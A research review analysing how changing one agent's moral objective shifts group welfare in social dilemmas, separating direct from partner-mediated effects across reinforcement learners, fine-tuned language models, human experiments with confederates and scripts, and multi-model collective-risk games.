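In the volunteer's dilemma, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2, so the best reply to a cooperator is to defect. In the stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1, so the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate.

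When its partner was a script that always cooperates, the selfish learner learned to exploit it in the volunteer's dilemma and cooperate with it in the stag hunt. When its partner was a utilitarian learner, which also ended up always cooperating, the selfish learner cooperated in just over 40% of runs in the volunteer's dilemma and just over 55% in the stag hunt.

Early learning probably explains the difference. While the utilitarian is still moving at random, cooperating and defecting both earn the selfish learner an average of 3 points in either game. The selfish learner can then come to favor one move by chance, and its exploration may fade before it learns that its partner has changed.

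The published figures for the volunteer's dilemma allow an approximate split between the direct and mediated effects. Selfish pairs cooperated mutually in 21% of runs and defected mutually in at most 25%. At 25%, each player cooperates 48% of the time and group welfare averages 5.96 points. If one player is a utilitarian that always cooperates, group welfare is 7 points plus the partner's cooperation rate. With the partner still cooperating 48% of the time, the direct effect is 7.48 − 5.96 = 1.52 points. The partner's cooperation then falls to about 43%, so the mediated effect is about −0.05 points, which is far too small to distinguish from chance over 100 runs.

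Longer learning could overturn this result. If every selfish player eventually found its one-round best reply, one player in a selfish pair would cooperate and the other would defect, for a total of 7. A selfish player paired with a utilitarian would always defect, and the total would again be 7. The utilitarian would determine who volunteers but would not raise group welfare. The repeated game allows other outcomes, but the gain of almost 1.5 points at round 10,000 could plausibly be temporary.

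In the stag hunt, longer learning should have the opposite effect. With a utilitarian agent, welfare is 5 points plus 5 times the selfish partner's cooperation rate, or about 7.8 at the end of training. It would reach 10 if the partner learned to cooperate every time.

The selfish baseline itself depends on how the agents learn. When the team kept exploration at a constant 5%, selfish pairs in the prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection in only a third of runs. In the other runs, one player exploited the other. Average welfare in a selfish pair is then about 4.67 instead of 4, so replacing one selfish player with a moral one would add only a third of a point if the new pair still produced 5.

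### Populations that choose their partners

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, a selfish learner can lose its partner by exploiting it, which couldn't happen in the pairs above. Sixteen agents learn together over 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent looks at the others' last moves, picks a partner and plays one prisoner's dilemma. Besides selfish and pro-social types, the population includes four antisocial types whose rewards reverse the pro-social ones. For instance, the anti-utilitarian tries to minimise the joint payoff.

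Being able to choose partners gives selfish agents a reason to cooperate, since a cooperative record may attract more games. Partner choice also helps them find cooperators to exploit. The study's finding that certain moral types steer selfish agents towards cooperation is therefore compatible with the lack of any such effect in pairs. But the moral agents may not be the only cause of that cooperation. In earlier work by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, which the paper cites, partner selection produced cooperation in a population of purely selfish learners.

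The design doesn't isolate the effect of one agent's objective. Each population has eight agents of one type and one of each other type, so moving from a selfish majority to a utilitarian majority changes seven agents' rewards. All the agents are also learning and can change whom they meet. To measure the partner-mediated effect, an experimenter would need to change only one agent's reward and record the others' partner choices as well as their moves.

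The utilitarian and equality rewards require an agent to know the other player's payoff. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tries to achieve cooperation without that information, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies social incentives in dilemmas where the players' positions are unequal.

### Moral fine-tuning of language models

After studying simple learners, Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, mainly with either a tit-for-tat partner or a second copy of the model that was also being trained. In additional runs, the training partner was a script that always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. All the main tests used the random script, so models from the main training runs were tested with a different kind of partner from the one they had trained with.

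The results of training against tit-for-tat allow a rough split between direct and partner-mediated effects. The model trained on its own score learned to defect, while the one trained on the joint score reached mutual cooperation. The payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. After the opening round, welfare is therefore 2 points per round with the first model and 6 with the second. Of the 4-point gain, 2 points come from the treated agent and 2 from tit-for-tat, which follows a fixed rule and does not learn.

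The selfish model also did badly for itself, earning about 1 point a round when steady cooperation would have earned 3. The paper calls the model's policy a Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat, but defection is the best reply only for an agent that gives little weight to later rounds. The training procedure probably rewarded each answer only for the points in that round, so the partner's later retaliation would not have reduced the reward for defecting.

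When two models trained together, the results were similar for the selfish and deontological rewards, but the utilitarian model defected slightly more. The main results compare types of reward rather than mixed pairs, so they don't show how a selfish model would respond during training if only its partner became moral.

The tests measure only direct effects, because a random partner ignores what the treated agent does. An agent that always cooperates would raise welfare by 2 points a round compared with one that always defects. The deontological model almost always cooperated after its partner cooperated and mostly defected after its partner defected, so with a random partner it would cooperate about half the time and add only about 1 point. It could do much better with a partner that returns cooperation, so a test with random partners understates the value of conditional cooperation.

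In another set of runs, the team trained the model on its own score for 500 episodes and then switched to a moral reward. This is closer to changing an existing agent's objective than training two separate models from the start. Cooperation rose after the switch but didn't reach the level of models trained on the moral reward throughout, although the models played similarly at test time. The effect of changing the objective therefore differs between the short run and the long run for the treated agent too.

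Lu and colleagues train GPT-4o before play and then leave its weights frozen. One of their games, a sequential prisoner's dilemma, is well suited to measuring a partner's reaction. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and the researchers ask the model how likely it is to cooperate after each possible move. Let these probabilities be x₂ after cooperation and x₃ after defection. With the payoffs from the opening example (3, 5, 0 and 1), switching the first player from defection to cooperation has

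direct effect = 3 − 2x₃, mediated effect = x₂ − x₃.

If the partner cooperates 80% of the time after the treated agent cooperates and 20% of the time after it defects, the direct effect would be 2.6 points and the mediated effect 0.6. An experimenter can calculate both without replaying any games, as long as the treated agent moves first and the partner learns nothing about it except that move.

The team also tested its models in a repeated pricing game between two firms. When the prompt encouraged collusion, the untrained GPT-4o set prices near the monopoly level. The self-interested model set lower prices, and the moral model set the lowest, though still above the competitive level. When the prompt emphasised competition, the self-interested model priced at the competitive level and the moral model priced well below it.

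This result is strange for a Kantian objective, because a firm that maximizes its profit as if its rival would charge the same price should choose the monopoly price. The moral model may have taken customers into account, or it may have learned a general idea of fair dealing instead of the utility function used to create its training data. The results also only compare types of model, so they can't separate the effect of one firm's price cut from that of its rival's response. Prices are usually strategic complements, so a selfish rival would probably cut its price too, which would reduce the firms' joint profit further and benefit customers.

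### Partners that compensate

*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) studies fixed agents whose partners learn. It models a collective-risk game, in which a group must reach a target together to avoid a disaster. Each of N players starts with an endowment b and can contribute a fraction c of it. If at least M players contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability r.

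The adaptive players belong to a population of 100. They usually update by comparing payoffs with another player and tending to copy the strategy that earned more. The fixed agents contribute with probability p, whatever the others do. In the payoff formula, either all the fixed agents in a group contribute or none does.

With six players, a 90% risk and a contribution of a tenth of the endowment, the adaptive players largely offset the fixed agents' behaviour. If the target requires three contributors and three fixed agents always contribute, the others have no reason to contribute. If the fixed agents never contribute, the others must reach the target themselves, and they cooperate more.

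In a simplified version with one treated agent, this can hide the direct effect completely. Suppose b is 1, the target is three contributors, and the partners supply exactly the number still needed.

| Group welfare | Three partners contribute | Two partners contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated agent doesn't contribute** | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| **Treated agent contributes** | 5.6 | 5.7 |

When the treated agent starts to contribute, one partner stops, and welfare stays at 5.7, so the total effect is zero. If the treated agent changes first, the direct effect is −0.1, because its contribution is unnecessary, and the mediated effect is 0.1. If the partner changes first, its withdrawal makes disaster likely and lowers welfare by 5.3 points. The treated agent's contribution then prevents that and restores the 5.3 points.

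When five of the six players must contribute, adding many highly cooperative fixed agents makes the adaptive players cooperate more, instead of compensating by contributing less. A player gains from contributing only if that contribution completes the target, and reliable contributors make that more likely. Cooperative agents can therefore encourage effort when the target is high, even though the same agents can crowd it out when the target is low.

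Terrucha and colleagues vary the fixed agents' probability of contributing rather than a moral objective, but a researcher can still use their equations to separate direct from partner-mediated effects. This involves calculating how often adaptive players contribute beside uncooperative agents, then combining that behaviour with the payoffs from playing beside cooperative ones. The model uses evolution as a stand-in for human learning, so its predictions need testing on people.

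### The long run and the frozen partner

Suppose again that a partner in the opening prisoner's dilemma cooperates only because the treated agent punishes every defection, and that the treated agent then starts to cooperate unconditionally. As long as both players cooperate, the history is the same as before. A frozen partner that defects only when provoked therefore keeps cooperating, and welfare stays at 6 points a round however many games they play.

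A partner that is still learning will occasionally try defecting. Because the treated agent no longer retaliates, the partner learns to defect, and welfare falls to 5. The long-run effect is −1, mediated entirely by the change in the partner's policy. Playing more games with the frozen partner would not reveal that change.

To separate the two, let π_k(0) be the partner's policy after k training updates beside a selfish agent, and π_k(1) its policy after the same number beside a moral one. E[W(a, π)] is average welfare when the treated agent has objective a and the partner uses policy π. Then

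total effect after k updates = {E[W(1, π_k(0))] − E[W(0, π_k(0))]} + {E[W(1, π_k(1))] − E[W(1, π_k(0))]}.

The first bracket is the effect when the partner is frozen after training with the selfish agent. It includes the partner's reactions during a game, so it isn't the direct effect defined earlier. The second bracket is the additional effect of retraining that partner with the moral agent. As with the other splits, the sizes of the two effects can differ if the partner's policy is changed first.

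An experimenter can measure all the terms by saving copies of the partner and pairing them with each version of the treated agent. But the result depends on k, the partner's reward and how much the partner explores. A language model with frozen weights that carries notes from one game to the next falls between a fixed partner and one that learns, because the notes let it adapt.

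## Human groups with committed cooperators

In an experiment with people, a researcher can fix one player's behavior, using an instructed actor or a scripted computer, and observe how the others respond. Such experiments measure how partners react to behavior, which is only part of the effect of changing an agent's moral objective. A new objective might produce less consistent behavior than an actor's, or might not change the agent's behavior at all.

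In other studies, researchers look for people who happened to cooperate all the time, rather than placing cooperators in groups themselves. These people's groups may differ from other groups in ways that have nothing to do with them.

### Asking people how they would react

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked each player in a one-round public goods game how much they would give for every possible average gift by the rest of the group. This variant of the strategy method measures the whole reply function B(a) from the equilibrium formula. It therefore shows what the same person would do in a selfish group and in a generous one, which an ordinary round can't show.

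About a third of the subjects were free riders, who gave nothing no matter what the others gave, and another 50% were conditional cooperators. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found much the same pattern. Very few people gave a positive amount regardless of what others did.

A short calculation turns these replies into a partner-mediated effect. Take the earlier public goods game with four players, 10 points each and a factor of 2, so that every point given adds 1 point to group welfare. The treated agent switches from giving nothing to giving all 10 points, which is a direct effect of 10. Suppose each partner either matches the average gift of the other three players or gives nothing. If k of the three partners are matchers, and they see the others' gifts and keep adjusting until their own settle,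 each matcher's gift m satisfies

m = [10 + (k − 1)m] / 3, so m = 10 / (4 − k).

| Matchers among the three partners | Gift by each matcher | Partner-mediated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |

Three matchers add nine times as much as one matcher because they also react to each other. If half of all people are matchers and groups form at random, the mediated effect averages 8.75 points and the total effect averages 18.75.

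Real conditional cooperators tend to give somewhat less than the others do. If each gives 80% of the average instead of the full average, the mediated effect falls by about a third, from 8.75 to about 5.9 points. Their reaction still adds to the direct effect, whereas the reaction of selfish partners in the crowding-out models subtracts from it.

### Placed contributors and natural ones

Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, studied whether one persistent giver can change a group over many rounds, which a schedule for a one-round game doesn't show. They used four-person public goods games and called someone who gives in every round a consistent contributor. They first looked for such people in two existing data sets, then ran two experiments in which a confederate, someone secretly working for the experimenter, joined randomly chosen groups and always gave.

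The first data set covered 35 games of six rounds, nine of which included at least one consistent contributor. The other members of those groups gave in 1.96 of the last four rounds on average, compared with 1.34 in groups without one. These averages imply a 46% increase, although the paper reports 60%. In the second data set, 108 economics students made ten decisions over a month. In groups with a consistent contributor, the other members gave in 3.34 of the last six rounds on average, compared with 1.62 in groups without one.

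These comparisons can't show who influenced whom, because a conditional cooperator in a generous group never has a reason to stop giving and so looks exactly like a consistent contributor. Since Thöni and Volk found that unconditional giving is very rare, many of the natural contributors may have been conditional cooperators. Consistent contributors were also more common when giving returned more to the giver. In the second data set, 13 of 40 students gave in every round when each point returned 0.75, but only 6 of 68 did when it returned 0.30.

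The experiments with confederates avoid this problem. In the first, 48 students played 20 rounds and knew when the game would end. Each player received 60 units a round and could keep them or give them up so that each of the four members received 40. With a confederate in the group, the other members gave in 9.50 of the last 16 rounds on average, compared with 6.95 in the control groups. The difference was largest near the end, when they gave in 65% of the last five rounds, compared with 36% in the control groups.

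The published earnings are enough to split this effect into direct and partner-mediated parts. Each gift adds 100 units to group welfare, and in this game the split is the same whichever change is counted first. Groups with a confederate earned 10,587 units and control groups earned 8,780, a total effect of 1,807. The confederate made about ten more gifts than an average control member, which accounts for 1,005 units. The other members' additional gifts account for the remaining 802, or 44%.

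However, these figures leave out one control group, which Weber and Murnighan excluded because one member gave every time in the first 18 rounds. That group belongs in the comparison because the confederate is being compared with whoever would otherwise have been randomly assigned that seat, and some of those people give nearly every time. Including the group lowers the partner-mediated effect to between 340 and 490 units, or 28% to 35% of the total, depending on what its members did in the first four rounds.

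The same issue matters more in the second experiment. Consistent contributors emerged naturally in five of the nine control groups, and the paper treats those five as a separate condition. The last column below recombines all nine control groups using the published averages.

| Average gifts per person in the last 16 rounds | Groups with a confederate, other members only | Control groups used in the paper's comparison | All control groups |
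|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Second experiment | 11.2 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The paper reports that in the second experiment, members of groups with a contributor gave almost three times as often as members of groups without one, but the randomised comparison shows an increase of about a quarter. Giving was higher with the confederate in both experiments, by 1.2 and 2.2 gifts, but with only 14 and 20 groups, differences of this size could plausibly be due to chance.

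Weber and Murnighan think that a consistent contributor makes cooperation look like the group's norm. Their pooled analysis of 93 people found that perceived norms accounted for part of that contributor's effect. But people answered the questions about norms after playing, so those who had given often may have reported a cooperative norm because of their own choices.

The confederate was instructed to give and had no moral objective in the game. An agent that maximises the group's total would also give in every round if it took the other players' gifts as fixed, so the results are informative about that agent. An agent with a duty to reciprocate would stop giving in a selfish group, so its partners would be reacting to different behaviour.

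The results may not extend to pairs either. Weber and Murnighan cite older two-player experiments in which people exploited unconditional cooperators, often after realising that the cooperators would not retaliate. In a group of four, a person who sees one member give every time may also expect the other two to give, but a pair has no other members whose behaviour could change.

### Reactions that spread through a population

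A cooperator can also affect people who play with someone else. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas over 20 weekdays. After each game, everyone got a new anonymous partner, chosen at random. Players got 5 each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1.

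Selfish players who know that a game lasts ten rounds should defect from the start, by the backward reasoning described earlier. During the first week, people gradually began to defect earlier in each game. This change stopped around day 7, and the overall cooperation rate never fell below 84%.

Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 of the players, whom they call resilient cooperators. From day 7 on, in at least 80% of their games, these players cooperated until their partner defected. They earned less than the other players every day from day 2 on. The other 58 learned to defect in the last few rounds but still gained from cooperating earlier, because many of their partners would cooperate back.

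The researchers did not place the resilient cooperators in the experiment, so it has no comparison group without them. They simulated one instead, using computer players that usually chose whatever had the highest payoff against the opponents they had met. Without resilient cooperators, defection began earlier and earlier in the game, reaching the first round within 400 games. When 40% of the players were resilient cooperators, this shift stopped near the end of the game, and cooperation stayed stable for at least 4,000 games. The outcome changed sharply when resilient cooperators made up roughly 10% of the players.

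If the simulation is right, the partner-mediated effect of converting one agent depends on how many cooperators are already present. A lone convert among selfish players would have little effect, but one that brought the population past the threshold could have a large one. Much of the effect would occur in games the convert doesn't play, because its former partners carry what they have learned into games with new opponents. An experimenter who recorded only the convert's own games would miss this part of the effect.

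The study also shows that conduct reveals little about values. In the exit survey, some players said they had cooperated for the other person's benefit, and others mentioned fairness or guilt. Others thought cooperation was profitable in such a long experiment, and some gave no reason beyond the rule they followed. Mao and colleagues don't attribute any one motive to the resilient cooperators, and the cooperators' partners couldn't have done so either, because they saw only moves.

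### The same rule against different scripts

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) used randomly assigned scripts instead of confederates. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against one of four reactive scripts, without knowing whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Players earned €0.30 each for mutual cooperation and €0.10 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned €0.50 and the cooperator nothing.

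Two scripts were extortionate and two were generous, with one strong and one mild version of each type. Each script picked its moves at random, with probabilities that depended only on the previous round.

| Probability that the script cooperates | Strong extortion | Strong generosity |
|---|---|---|
| In the first round | 0 | 1 |
| After both cooperated | 0.692 | 1 |
| After only the script cooperated | 0 | 0.182 |
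| After only the person cooperated | 0.538 | 1 |
| After both defected | 0 | 0.364 |

These probabilities create a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. Against all four scripts, a person earns the most by cooperating in every round. The extortionate scripts then receive the larger share of the gains from cooperation, while the generous ones never earn more than the person does.

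People didn't simply maximise their earnings. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate scripts and in 67.7% with the generous ones. The extortionate scripts earned more than their human opponents, but less than the generous scripts did. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the low cooperation as costly punishment. Cooperating 10% less with the strong extortioner cost the script €0.029 a round and the person €0.011.

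A simpler explanation is that people followed one fixed rule, with no special response to extortion, which could produce three quarters of the difference. Across the experiment, people cooperated 81.1% of the time after the script had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Someone who followed those rates would, in the long run, cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate scripts and 63% with the generous ones. This doesn't rule out punishment, because the two rates are averages over all four scripts, and a wish to punish may be why people follow such a rule.

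The earnings also allow a rough split between direct and partner-mediated effects. Together, the person and the script earned about €0.32 a round with strong extortion and €0.52 with strong generosity. If people had faced the generous script but still cooperated at random in 34.2% of rounds (their average against the two extortionate scripts), the script would have cooperated in about 52% of rounds and the pair would have earned about €0.42. So roughly half of the €0.20 gain is direct, and the other half comes from people cooperating more and from the script's replies to that cooperation.

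People may resist less when the extortioner has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the partners of extortionate players cooperated about as much as other people's partners did. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents instead of 22.1, and their partners earned 16.1 instead of 22.1, so the pair's total hardly changed. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down when players attempted extortion. The extortioners in both studies chose to play that way, so neither study assigned them at random, as the studies with scripted players did.

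### Who the partner seems to be

People may react to a player's identity as well as their moves. In Weber and Murnighan's second experiment, the confederate appeared as a PhD student in some groups and as a part-time secretary in others. The confederate gave in every round in both roles, but the other members gave 12.3 times in the last 16 rounds with the PhD student and 9.7 times with the secretary.

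All members of the secretary's groups ranked the secretary as the least influential person. Weber and Murnighan conclude that people overlook the influence of a low-status contributor. But these groups gave only 0.8 more gifts per person than the full set of control groups, so the members may have judged the secretary's influence correctly.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether people treat a chatbot differently from another person. The 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80% chance of a game continuing after every round. Participants knew whether their partner was another participant or a chatbot running on GPT-5.2.

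When partners chatted before every round, people cooperated in 84.7% of rounds with the chatbot and 76.3% with another person. This difference of 8.4 percentage points was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it shrank to 3.0 points in the last three games. The estimated strategies differed more. About 40% of people seemed to cooperate unconditionally with the chatbot, compared with 15% with a person. An estimated 40% played tit-for-tat with a human partner, and none did with the chatbot.

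If people's cooperation depends less on what their partner does when the partner is a machine, changing a machine's conduct should produce a smaller partner-mediated effect than changing a person's. However, unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat can be told apart only after somebody defects, and just 16% of the rounds with the chatbot followed a defection.

The experiment also changed more than people's beliefs about their partner. The chatbot almost always opened with cooperation and wrote long messages explaining its strategy, while people usually sent each other a few words. People had 120 seconds to chat with the chatbot and 40 seconds with each other, and the two versions ran at different universities. The gap was already about 6 points in the first round of each game, before anyone had seen a move in that game but after the players had chatted. Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask people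 what they expected from their partner. A cleaner test would give everyone the same scripted moves and messages and tell only half of them that their partner is a machine.

Talking had a much clearer effect. Without chat, people cooperated with the chatbot in 48.9% of rounds. A single conversation before each game raised this to 84.1%. In the first round, people's cooperation rose from 58% to 92%, although the chatbot opened cooperatively in at least 89% of games with or without chat. People were therefore reacting to the conversation rather than to a change in the chatbot's opening moves. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those games.

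A new moral objective could change what an agent says as well as what it does. If partners can talk to the treated agent, an experimenter who replays only its moves would omit its messages, which may be the main cause of the partners' reaction.

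## Language models beside scripted partners and beside other models

An experimenter can clear a language model's memory between games, so the same model can play with a script and then with another model without remembering either. Three groups of researchers have tested models this way. None of them changed one agent's moral objective, but their results are still useful for studying both direct and partner-mediated effects. A script can hold the partners' behaviour fixed when the model is the treated agent. It can also stand in for the treated agent when the model is the partner, and the model's response is then the kind of reaction that produces a partner-mediated effect.

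### A shared target and a risk of disaster

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a collective-risk game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool and then sees what everyone gave. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they didn't give. If it falls short, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

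If the players split the target equally, each player gives 20 units, or 2 a round, which the paper calls the fair share. A group that reaches the target exactly keeps 120 units in total. A group that gives nothing keeps an expected 240(1 − p) units, where p is the risk, so the target is worth reaching only if p is above one half. At zero risk, giving only reduces what the group keeps.

The team ran 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. In some games, copies of one model filled all six seats. At every positive risk, all the models except Grok gave roughly the fair share, even when the risk was so low that the group would have done better by giving nothing. Strong risk aversion could explain this, but not why every model except Luna also gave when the risk was zero.

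Grok and Qwen both failed, Grok by continuing to give after the pool was full and Qwen by typically giving 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Qwen's groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Gemini was the most regular, giving exactly 2 units in every round in 99.7% of seats.

### One model and five scripts

In another 1,000 games, one model played with five identical scripted partners and wasn't told that they followed a script. Depending on the game, the partners always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group. A copying partner gave 2 in the first round, and in each later round gave the allowed amount closest to the average that the other five players had given in the previous round.

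The copying script reads the history of play, but its behavior never changed in these games. If the model gave nothing while everyone else gave 2, the average was 1.6 and the copiers gave 2 again. If the model gave 4, the average was 2.4 and the copiers still gave 2. At least three seats would have had to give nothing before the copiers did the same. The scripted games therefore contain no partner-mediated effect.

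The model's best reply is to give nothing if its partners always give 0, because it can't reach the target alone, or if they always give 4, because they reach it without help. If the partners always give 2 or copy the group, its best reply is to give nothing when the risk is below one half and 20 units when it is above.

Across the three scripts that gave a constant amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in how much Claude, Gemini, Luna and Qwen gave. Risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%, whereas risk would have explained half for a player that always made the best reply. Grok followed neither pattern.

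Although the models responded to their partners, they played only 186 of the 1,000 games optimally, and in all 186 the optimal play was the fair share. In 700 games, the only best reply was to give nothing, and no model did so in any of them.

| Average units given by the model | Partners always give 0 | Of which wasted knowingly* | Partners always give 4 | Of which wasted knowingly* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
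| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 32.9 | 16.2 |

*Units given after the history already showed that the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it.

A model that doesn't know its partners are scripts may give in the early rounds to test whether they will join in. It no longer has that reason once the outcome is settled. With partners that give nothing, this usually happens after six rounds, because six players giving 4 units in each of the last four rounds would add only 96. Qwen still gave 12.1 of the 16 units it could give after that point. The models may not have known that some of this giving was wasted, since the prompt didn't show the running total and they may have added it up wrongly.

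If the model is treated as the partner, the table shows how it responds to more generous scripted players. When the scripts went from giving 0 to giving 4, Claude gave about twice as much and Luna about half as much. Gemini gave 13.8 units with scripts that gave 0 and 10.9 with scripts that gave 4. With scripts that always gave 2, it always reached the target, so it must have given at least 20. Its giving therefore rises and then falls as the scripted players become more generous, partly because it stops once the pool is full. Qwen's giving follows the opposite pattern, falling from 29.9 units to about 18 and then rising to 20.4. Testing only the two extreme scripts would miss both patterns. In the terms of the equilibrium models, the partner's move can be a complement at one level of giving and a substitute at another.

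These reactions are to five seats changing together. A single treated agent changes one seat in six, and its partners may barely notice.

### Two models at one table

Huynh's team also seated every pair of models together in 1,500 games, where both sides could react. The games used risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the team varied how many of the six seats each model filled.

Luna provides the most direct comparison between scripted and adaptive partners. It gave about 20 units in most games with copies of itself, 10.5 beside five Grok seats, and 4.5 beside five scripts that always gave 4. Grok is also generous, but less extreme and less regular than the script, which may be why Luna reduced its giving less beside Grok. Using the script to predict Luna's reaction to a generous model would have overestimated that reduction.

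Beside five Grok seats, Claude and Gemini also gave less than the fair share, but mainly because they stopped when the pool was full. Luna gave less from the start. This is consistent with Terrucha and colleagues' prediction that players compensate when they are beside committed contributors. Luna's lower giving raises group welfare here, because the pool fills without its units and anything it keeps is a gain.

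The researchers also checked whether Grok's opening move influenced its partners. In games where Grok gave more in its opening move, Claude and Gemini gave less in total. The researchers warn that this association doesn't show causation, because Grok's opening moves weren't randomised.

Qwen had the largest effect of any model in a single seat. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. When the pool entered the last round short by one round of fair shares, Qwen gave nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini in 0.1%.

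Suppose all six players give 2 units a round for nine rounds, and Qwen alone gives nothing in the tenth. The pool ends at 118, 2 units short of the target. At a risk of 90%, this lowers the group's expected total from 120 units to 12.2. Qwen is also worse off. It keeps 22 units instead of 20, but even at a risk of 10% those are worth only 19.8 on average. Its last move seems to depend on the round number, since in self-play it skipped the last round equally often whether or not the pool needed its contribution.

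Groups of Claude or Grok still reached the target with the same Qwen seat, because they gave more than the target required. The damage one agent does here depends on how much its partners give beyond what is needed, even if they never react to it. Conversely, adding a single Grok seat to five Qwen seats prevented the disaster in most games. The Grok seat kept less than its partners, since everyone at a table faces the same disaster and whoever gives less keeps more.

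That rule has a longer-term effect if agents are replaced according to their earnings. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents tend to copy whoever earns more. When the population was a single group of six, Qwen did best, and at a risk of 90% the group reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. An operator who keeps the highest earners would therefore change which partners an agent meets, in addition to any reaction from partners during a game.

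### Rewriting Qwen's last move

In 323 of the mixed games, the group included at least one Qwen player and missed the target. Huynh and colleagues recalculated these games, changing every zero that Qwen gave in the last round to 2 and keeping all other recorded moves the same. With that change, 92% of them, or about 297 games, would have reached the target.

This calculation holds the partners' moves fixed, like the replays described earlier. Forcing Qwen to give 2 units in the tenth round would not change its partners' moves, because players move simultaneously and nobody sees that round before the game ends. The usual objection, that partners would have responded to the change, therefore does not apply here.

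The objection applies again if Qwen's objective is changed, because a version of Qwen whose objective was its table's success might also give more in the third or fourth round, and its partners could react to that. Huynh's team therefore describes the 92% as an arithmetic counterfactual, not a tested intervention. The calculation also changes every Qwen seat at a table, and a table could have up to five, so it isn't always a change to one agent.

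The mixed games have further limits. They used only one prompt, which said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Each model's seats also formed a block, so the effect of a certain partner is hard to separate from the effect of seat position. Each combination of models, seats and risk had ten games.

### An instruction to care only about oneself

One part of the study did change an objective. It added an opening to a neutrally worded prompt, telling the player that it cared only about its own final cash payoff.

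| Average units given at zero risk | Neutral wording | With the own-payoff instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Gifts are wasted at zero risk, so the selfish instruction made most groups richer there. Six Claude seats kept about 238 units instead of 132. At positive risk, only Luna's giving rose strongly with the risk under this instruction, from 7.7 units at 10% to 20.1 at 90%.

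All six seats received the instruction, so the study can't show what would happen if only one did. Dividing the gain by six wouldn't give that effect either. Each gift at zero risk reduces the group's payoff by the same amount whatever the others do, but a Claude seat that gave nothing may have done so partly because it saw the other five giving nothing. The team used a single phrasing and had no matching instruction to care about the group's payoff, so, as they point out, they can't separate the effect of stating a goal from the effect of the particular goal stated.

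### Replies that depend on the story

Backmann and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded, against one scripted opponent that always cooperated and one that always defected. The table shows their results averaged over the three moral descriptions (honest reporting, users' privacy and environmentally safe production) and over games with and without a rule that bankrupted any player whose payoff fell too low. For the two-player public goods game, the table shows the share of its endowment that the model gave.

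| Cooperation by the model (%) | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperator | Prisoner's dilemma, defector | Public goods, cooperator | Public goods, defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 54 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 44 | 92 | 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61 | 15 | 98 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 27 | 86 | 60 |
| o3-mini | 28 | 5 | 77 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 6 | 78 | 31 |
| Deepseek-V3 | 9 | 16 | 49 | 17 |
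| Deepseek-R1 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 9 |
| Qwen-3 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 5 |

The gap between a language model's two rates in a game roughly indicates how much that model, as a partner, would reward a treated agent for starting to cooperate. Deepseek-R1 would reward it substantially in the public goods game but not at all in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude would do so in both. When the team fitted a statistical model to each language model's results, opponent type was the strongest predictor of behaviour only for Claude.

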